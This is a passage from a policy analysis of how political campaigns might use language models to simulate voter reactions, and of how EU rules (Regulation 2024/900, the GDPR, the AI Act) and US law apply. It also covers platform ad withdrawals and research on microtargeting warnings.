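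Costello and colleagues' finding that corrections can reverse false beliefs gives this decision some support. But a correction comes too late for someone who has already missed an election or who caught a disease after refusing the vaccine. With the category removed, no level of persuasive ability would by itself delay a release under the framework. However, the old assessments wouldn't have revealed the problem in the vaccine test, because they measured how persuasive a model's own messages were, not how well it could rank other people's messages.

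### Restricting harmful simulations

Hewitt and colleagues propose that developers restrict simulating experiments that could cause harm, with exemptions for researchers. Bickley similarly calls for safeguards against ranking, optimising or targeting harmful messages. Both proposals address the right activity, but harmful simulations will be hard to recognise because they look much like useful ones.

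Suppose that one simulation in 1,000 is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million simulations, it would flag 900 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 96% of its warnings would be false. Many of the false warnings would involve health researchers and fact-checkers, who work with the same posts as the people spreading them. Blocking every flagged simulation would therefore mostly hurt legitimate users. Reviewing an account's activity over time might work better, since an account that tests hundreds of anti-vaccine posts and no rebuttals is more suspicious than any single request.

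Exemptions would require the developer to check who its users are. Anthropic can already relax some safeguards for verified users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and OpenAI can grant approved partners exceptions to its policies. A similar scheme for persuasion research would need to admit independent academics as well as large institutions. OpenAI's policies currently prohibit "unsolicited safety testing," which could discourage outsiders from checking whether a newer model ranks harmful messages better than GPT-4 did.

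### Models that anyone can download

All these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Users can run an open-weight model privately and change it. Several such models predicted experimental effects well in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, and Lee and colleagues' smaller model, also open-weight, generally matched or beat conventional programs trained specifically to infer people's politics.

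A user banned by one company can switch to another model. In January 2024, OpenAI blocked the start-up Delphi after it made a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group supporting him. The group planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. Open models often have safeguards too, but ADL's *The Safety Divide* found that users could easily steer several popular ones into producing antisemitic and dangerous content. Someone ranking existing posts may not need to get around a safeguard at all.

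Restrictions on commercial models can still deter people who lack the skill or equipment to run their own, and they give investigators records to examine. They can't stop a determined group from simulating audience reactions in private, but that group has to get its message to voters, usually through a platform that has records of who paid for an ad and who saw it.

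## European rules on targeted political advertising, and what they miss

When a campaign simulates voters in private, a regulator can see little until the campaign publishes something. European law on political advertising mostly applies from that point, and its strictest rules apply only when someone uses personal data to decide who sees an ad. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), most of which has applied since 10 October 2025. It restricts matching messages to people, which language models do badly, but has much less effect on choosing one message for everyone, which they do better.

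### What the regulation requires

The regulation's definition of political advertising includes preparing, placing, publishing or spreading a message, online or offline. It covers messages from parties, candidates and other political actors unless they are purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or legislation, so a charity's paid ad for a climate bill could qualify. Personal opinions and ordinary journalism don't count unless a third party pays for them.

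The targeting rules apply to online ads. They cover advertisers who choose an audience using personal data, and platforms whose algorithms use personal data to decide who sees an ad. Both must meet three conditions:

- They collected the data directly from the person, not from a data broker or other third party.
- The person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
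- They don't profile people using especially sensitive data, which includes political opinions, ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation.

Consent can't override the last condition. The ban also covers sensitive information inferred from harmless data, even if the inference is wrong. A campaign therefore can't have a language model guess people's politics from their posts, as Lee and colleagues did, and then use those guesses to target online ads.

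With people's consent, advertisers can still target them by age, sex and place of residence, but not by party, which was the trait most likely to change a message's effect in the experiments used to test GPT-4. The regulation's preamble also suggests that ad sellers could limit targeting to combinations of up to five categories of data. This would do little to reduce persuasion, because targeting by a single trait gave the full benefit in the 2023 microtargeting trial.

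Every political ad sold or placed as a service must carry a label that names its sponsor and any election it concerns, and shows whether it was targeted. A longer transparency notice gives the amount spent, the source of the money and how long the ad will run. If the ad uses personal data for targeting or delivery, people must also be able to find out which groups it targets, why, and whether an AI system was used.

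National governments set the penalties for breaking the transparency rules, up to 6% of an organisation's annual income, budget or worldwide turnover. Data protection authorities enforce the targeting rules and can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The regulation sets no minimum penalty for transparency offences, as Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) point out in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Some countries may therefore impose fines too small to deter anyone, and advertising firms could choose to base themselves there.

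### A message for older rural women

Suppose a party in an EU country wants to win over older women in rural areas. It uses published census and survey tables to write 1,000 profiles of such women, then has a language model respond to six messages as each of them. A message about village bus services does best, so the party chooses it. The party's duties depend on who does the work and how the message reaches voters.

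| Step | Main duties under the regulation |
|---|---|
| The party runs the simulation itself | None |
| An outside firm runs it and helps choose or rewrite the message | The firm keeps records of its work and passes information to the ad's publisher |
| The party posts the message on its own page without paying anyone | No label |
| A newspaper or website sells the party an ad that all its readers see | Label and notice, plus an entry in a public archive if the ad is online |
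| A website uses location data to show the ad only in rural areas | All of these, plus consent and an explanation of the targeting |
| A social media platform's algorithm uses personal data to choose who sees the ad | The same, even if the party chose no audience |

Preparing a message counts as political advertising under the European rules, but work that a party does in-house falls only under the rules on targeting. Those rules don't cover using a language model to simulate how a demographic group would react to a message, because the simulation uses no personal data and doesn't send an ad to anyone.

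An outside firm has duties unless its service is "purely ancillary", meaning it has no direct influence on the ad's content or presentation and no direct control over its preparation or distribution. A company that only rents out simulation software would probably be exempt, but one that recommends or rewrites a message probably would not. If a company isn't exempt, its fee would be included in the total in the transparency notice, but the notice wouldn't show what the fee was for.

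The firm must, however, keep a record for seven years of the specific service it provided. Journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups and rival parties can ask for this record, and the firm normally has a month to respond. The record could reveal a simulation that voters would otherwise never hear about. But a party that subscribes to a language model and does the work itself creates no such record.

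A party can advertise by region without using personal data. It can deliver a leaflet to every home in a district, buy space in a local newspaper, or show the same ad to every visitor to a website about country life. If the website uses a visitor's phone location or IP address to decide whether to show the ad, it is usually processing personal data, in which case the consent rule applies.

The rule on platforms' algorithms partly closes the loophole found in the test of ads for a hike in Corsica, where wording alone changed who saw an ad on Meta's platforms. Meta would need users' consent before using their data to deliver a political ad. A party could still write the ad to appeal to older women, and the algorithm could still learn from the reactions of users who consented.

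A political party's newsletters to its members and subscribers are exempt from the targeting rules if the party uses only the data people gave when they signed up and sends each newsletter to everyone on its list. A party that sends a message about buses only to the older women on its list loses the exemption.

An advertiser that uses personal data to target a political ad has to explain why it chose the audience and describe any "additional analytical techniques" it used. A party that targeted older rural women because a simulation showed they would respond best would arguably have to disclose the simulation. This duty doesn't apply if the party shows the same message to everyone.

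There is a reasonable case for leaving this gap, since nobody's privacy suffers. Parties have always used published statistics to guess what voters want, and a strategist's guesses are no more public than a model's. But the regulation's preamble also includes a concern about campaigns that exploit the vulnerabilities of groups, which doesn't require data about any individual. If the party had used the simulation to test six ways to frighten older women about crime, it would have had no more duties than for a simulation about buses.

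### Data protection law and the AI Act

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. Published statistics normally fall outside it, and so does an invented profile such as "a 72-year-old widow in a village". The developer may have processed personal data when training the model, but the profile still isn't information about a real person.

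The answer changes if the party builds digital twins, because a twin made from a voter's interview or survey answers uses that person's data, probably including political opinions. The party would then need a legal basis such as explicit consent. Detailed profiles of a very small place could also identify someone by accident. If the party uses the simulation to label real women in its database as likely supporters, it is processing data about their political opinions, even though the simulation began with published tables.

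The EU's AI Act might apply even when no personal data is used. It prohibits using AI to manipulate or deceive people if this seriously impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. Old age is therefore a relevant vulnerability in the example, but sex is not.

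An honest message about buses would break neither rule. A false warning that older women could lose their pensions by voting would come much closer to breaking them. A regulator would still have to decide whether being deceived into not voting is "significant harm", and whether the party used AI to manipulate anyone when the model only answered strategists' questions. The false message itself might be easier to punish under national election law.

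The Act also classifies AI systems meant to influence elections or how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as managing risks, keeping technical records and providing human oversight. As Bressanelli and Bernardi explain, the category leaves out systems whose output people don't see directly, such as tools for campaign administration or logistics.

Voters in the example see a message written by a person and never see the simulated answers, so the exemption seems to cover the simulation. A court could read the exemption more narrowly, because choosing the most persuasive message is not really an administrative task. If the language model also wrote the message, voters would be reading its output and the exemption would not apply. A party that adapted a general-purpose chatbot for this job might also take on the duties of the system's provider.

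This distinction depends on what voters see, not on how much the AI influenced the campaign. A model that picks one of six human-written messages may affect more votes than one that improves the winning message's prose, but only the second is clearly in the high-risk category.

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Since 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act's bans on manipulation and exploiting vulnerability | Since 2 February 2025 |
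| Regulation 2024/900, main provisions | Since 10 October 2025 |
| AI Act's duties for systems meant to influence votes | Originally from 2 August 2026; Parliament and the member states' governments favoured 2 December 2027 |

The later date in the last row was still under negotiation when Bressanelli and Bernardi wrote in May 2026.

### Meta and Google stop selling political ads

Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online ads, stopped selling political ads in the EU before the regulation took effect, even though it doesn't ban them. Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024, arguing that the regulation's definition of political advertising covered so many issues that the company couldn't reliably identify such ads at scale. Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) cited "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Since 6 October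 2025, Meta has not allowed ads about politics, elections or social issues in the EU, although candidates can still post for free.

Hungary held the first closely studied national election after the withdrawal. In the first nine months of 2025, the ruling Fidesz party and its allies spent €9.2 million on political ads with Google and Meta, 87% of the Hungarian total, according to Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026). Most political ads then disappeared, but some still reached large audiences. SEE Check's *The Consequences of Meta’s Political Ad Ban* describes 181 ads that 14 Fidesz candidates placed on Facebook in January 2026. Meta classified only 19 of them as political and removed those.

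Fidesz also organised supporters to promote its posts and published far more short videos, many of them AI-generated. Journalists found about 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles that boosted Fidesz politicians' posts. Political Capital concluded that the organised supporters had only a modest effect and that paid ads had given Fidesz much broader reach. Fidesz lost the election. Hungarian fact-checkers cited by the Australian university UTS (2026) argue that the end of political ads did more good than harm, even though deepfakes and Russian-backed disinformation spread without paid ads.

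In Germany, mainstream parties lost more online advertising from the withdrawal than the far right did. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) reports that parties and other political groups spent around €14 million on online ads in the three months before the 2025 federal election. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of that. The CDU and SPD each spent about five times as much as the AfD, and the Greens spent about ten times as much. Before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, official spending had fallen to almost nothing.

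The effect on party competition therefore depends on who was buying ads before. Who Targets Me thinks the loss of ads probably influenced the Saxony-Anhalt result, but it doesn't estimate how many votes changed. Experiments suggest that political ads usually change few votes.

Enforcement problems have continued elsewhere. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported in September that politicians in Ireland were still advertising on Meta, which removes such ads when alerted to them. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* found a similar weakness in Hungary, where platforms acted on individual reports but didn't detect patterns across many ads or accounts.

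The public record of political ads has also shrunk, because Google deleted seven years of them from its European archive. The regulation provides for a public European archive that keeps each online ad for seven years after it last ran, but this archive did not yet exist in May 2026. When it opens, it will contain few ads from Google or Meta unless the platforms have to add political ads that ran despite their bans. Bressanelli and Bernardi recommend requiring this. Money may also move to influencers and public relations firms, where it is harder to trace, according to an opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme.

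Even a complete archive would show only the messages a campaign published. Readers could discover that a party had promised lower fuel taxes to drivers and higher ones to environmentalists, but not whether it had first simulated both groups' reactions or which messages it had rejected.

Since the withdrawal, campaigns that use simulation can no longer compare political ads on real Facebook users, so they may find simulated tests more attractive. They have also lost an easy way to send each group a different ad, which probably gives them more reason to look for a single message that works on everyone.

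### The United States

In the United States, the same party could then target older rural women by name. No federal law requires campaigns to get consent before targeting political ads with personal data, or bans them from using data about people's political opinions. Many states' voter registers list party membership, which campaigns can combine with data they buy.

US federal election rules focus on who paid for an ad. The Federal Election Commission requires many paid online ads to name their sponsor. In September 2024 it declined to write special rules for AI, saying that the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applies regardless of the technology used. Earlier that year, the Federal Communications Commission decided that restrictions on automated calls with artificial voices also cover AI-generated voices. Neither decision applies to simulations of audience reactions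 that only strategists see.

More than twenty US states restrict deceptive AI-generated images, video or audio in elections, but these laws don't apply to choosing between honest messages. State privacy laws mostly regulate businesses and generally don't cover campaigns.

Stricter state laws would face a constitutional obstacle because the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down on free-speech grounds a California law against deceptive election deepfakes. A law limiting how campaigns choose honest messages would probably be even harder to defend.

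In 2018 Google and Facebook stopped selling ads for state and local campaigns in Washington State after it tightened its disclosure rules, which did not restrict targeting. This suggests that transparency rules alone can be enough to make platforms leave a market. Who Targets Me argues that the EU went too far by adding targeting rules to a law that should mainly have required transparency, and that Meta and Google would probably have stayed in the European market under a narrower law. The Washington case is a reason to doubt that they would have stayed, though Washington is a far smaller market than the EU, so the platforms had less to lose by leaving it.

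### Simulated polls and professional standards

A campaign can also publish the results of its simulation. If it announces that 58% of rural women support its bus policy, readers will assume that someone surveyed them. Under Regulation 2024/900, a paid ad containing this figure would need a label naming the party, but the label wouldn't have to mention that the responses were simulated. The regulation doesn't cover the accuracy of an ad's content.

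Polling laws may not cover simulated polls either. France, for example, regulates the publication of election polls, but its law defines a poll as a survey that questions a sample of a population. A simulation may fall outside that definition because no one is questioned. The AI Act requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated material about public matters, but it isn't clear that this covers a simulated percentage in an article written by a person.

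Professional bodies already have rules that would expose a simulated poll if its publisher followed them. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) expects its members to disclose who paid for a published survey, the questions used and how the researchers found their sample. Members who followed this rule would have to disclose that a simulated poll had no respondents. ESOMAR, an international market-research association, publishes questions that clients can ask companies selling AI-based research, including how the system works and how people oversee it. These standards help clients and readers, but a political consultancy that belongs to neither body can ignore them.

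A useful disclosure would also keep publishers from reporting a misleading margin of error. The usual formula gives a poll of 5,000 people a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. A publisher could apply it to 5,000 simulated people, but the formula measures only random sampling error. The census-based simulation by Morris and colleagues used 5,000 simulated people and was still off by 6.7 points on average. The publisher should instead report how far earlier simulations on similar questions were from real results, and how many real people it interviewed.

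The research organisation NORC argues in *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. NORC runs surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but correcting simulations and testing them independently both require real answers for comparison. A fair test would have the vendor submit its predictions before anyone collects the answers, as Verasight did with the Senate elections.

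The cost of such a test depends on what the vendor claims. At Swayable's prices, an experiment with 2,000 people costs $5,000. If 2,000 people are just enough to measure a message's average effect, measuring a subgroup difference half as large takes 16 times as many people and costs $80,000. Requiring vendors to validate every claim about groups would therefore pressure most of them to stop making such claims, which might be good, since few vendors have evidence for them.

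### Warning the people who see an ad

Labels might protect voters if knowing that an ad is targeted makes it less persuasive. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested this in three studies, reported in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*. They recruited people who scored especially high or low on openness to experience, the trait used in Simchon and colleagues' earlier research on matching ads to personality. Each person rated the text of 15 real political ads, ten that suited their personality and five that did not. Before five of the matching ads, a pop-up warned that the ad seemed to use a style tailored to them, and stayed on the screen until they closed it.

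The table shows the results in points on a five-point scale of persuasiveness.

| Study | Participants | Advantage of targeted ads without a warning | How much the warning reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

The warnings did not remove the advantage in any study. Only the last reduction was statistically significant, by a narrow margin. Carrella and colleagues consider all three reductions too small to matter in practice.

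The three studies may have set too strict a standard for counting a warning as effective. They treated effects of up to 0.126 points as practically zero, but that is between 59% and 85% of the advantage the warnings were meant to remove. Averaging the studies, with more weight for the more precise ones, gives a reduction of about 0.04 points from an advantage of about 0.18, or roughly a quarter. The studies are good evidence that a warning doesn't cancel the effect of targeting, but weaker evidence that it does nothing.

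Earlier research reviewed by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people are harder to persuade when they are told that a message is meant to persuade them. The pop-up may have worked differently because it told people that an ad suited them, which some could have taken as a recommendation. Participants also knew that their personality scores came from a survey they had agreed to take. A warning that a party had secretly bought their data might have bothered them more.

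The studies measured how persuasive participants found the ads, not whether the ads changed their minds. The untargeted ads were also a poor match for these participants, so targeted ads might have had a smaller advantage over a good general ad. Carrella and colleagues suggest that warnings could still make people less likely to click on or share an ad, but they did not test this.

A European label is less intrusive than a pop-up that people have to close, so it probably protects readers even less. It is mainly useful to journalists, researchers and rival parties, who can see who paid for the ad and challenge its claims. In the example of the older rural women, the ad would carry no warning about targeting if the party showed it to everyone.

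### Free speech and small campaigns

Critics of the regulation worry that it will discourage legitimate political speech. Charities and campaign groups often buy ads about issues without supporting any party, and Bressanelli and Bernardi report these groups' concern that a broad reading of the definition could hinder this work. Under the Commission's guidelines, such an ad counts as political only if it is both likely and designed to influence a political process. A group may still not know in advance how a regulator will judge its ad, and a platform that wants to avoid mistakes can refuse it. One proposal is for each country to list the political topics before an election, but a government could use such a list against its opponents.

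Meta argues that online ads are a cost-effective way for candidates to reach people. Newcomers need this most, because they have fewer followers and get less news coverage. But in Hungary, the ruling party was by far the biggest buyer of online ads, and the opposition won after most of those ads disappeared. Losing cheap ads hurts a new candidate more when rivals already have large audiences of their own than when those rivals depended on outspending everyone else.

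Fixed compliance costs also take up a larger share of a small campaign's budget. A cost of €2,000, for example, would be 40% of a €5,000 advertising budget but 0.2% of a €1 million one. The regulation exempts smaller publishers from reporting their political ad revenue each year and gives small firms more time to answer some requests, but their ads still need labels and notices. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) announced a 4 November meeting with interested groups on making the law clearer and easier to follow.

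Extending the law to private simulations would be harder. Parties must be free to discuss what to tell voters, and it is difficult to define a simulation in a way that excludes a volunteer who asks a chatbot how farmers might react to a speech. Officials would have to inspect parties' unpublished plans to enforce the rule, and those officials may answer to a government that one of the parties is trying to defeat. A duty to disclose that published "polls" are simulated would avoid most of these problems because it would apply only to figures that a campaign chose to make public. Campaigns could comply by adding one sentence.
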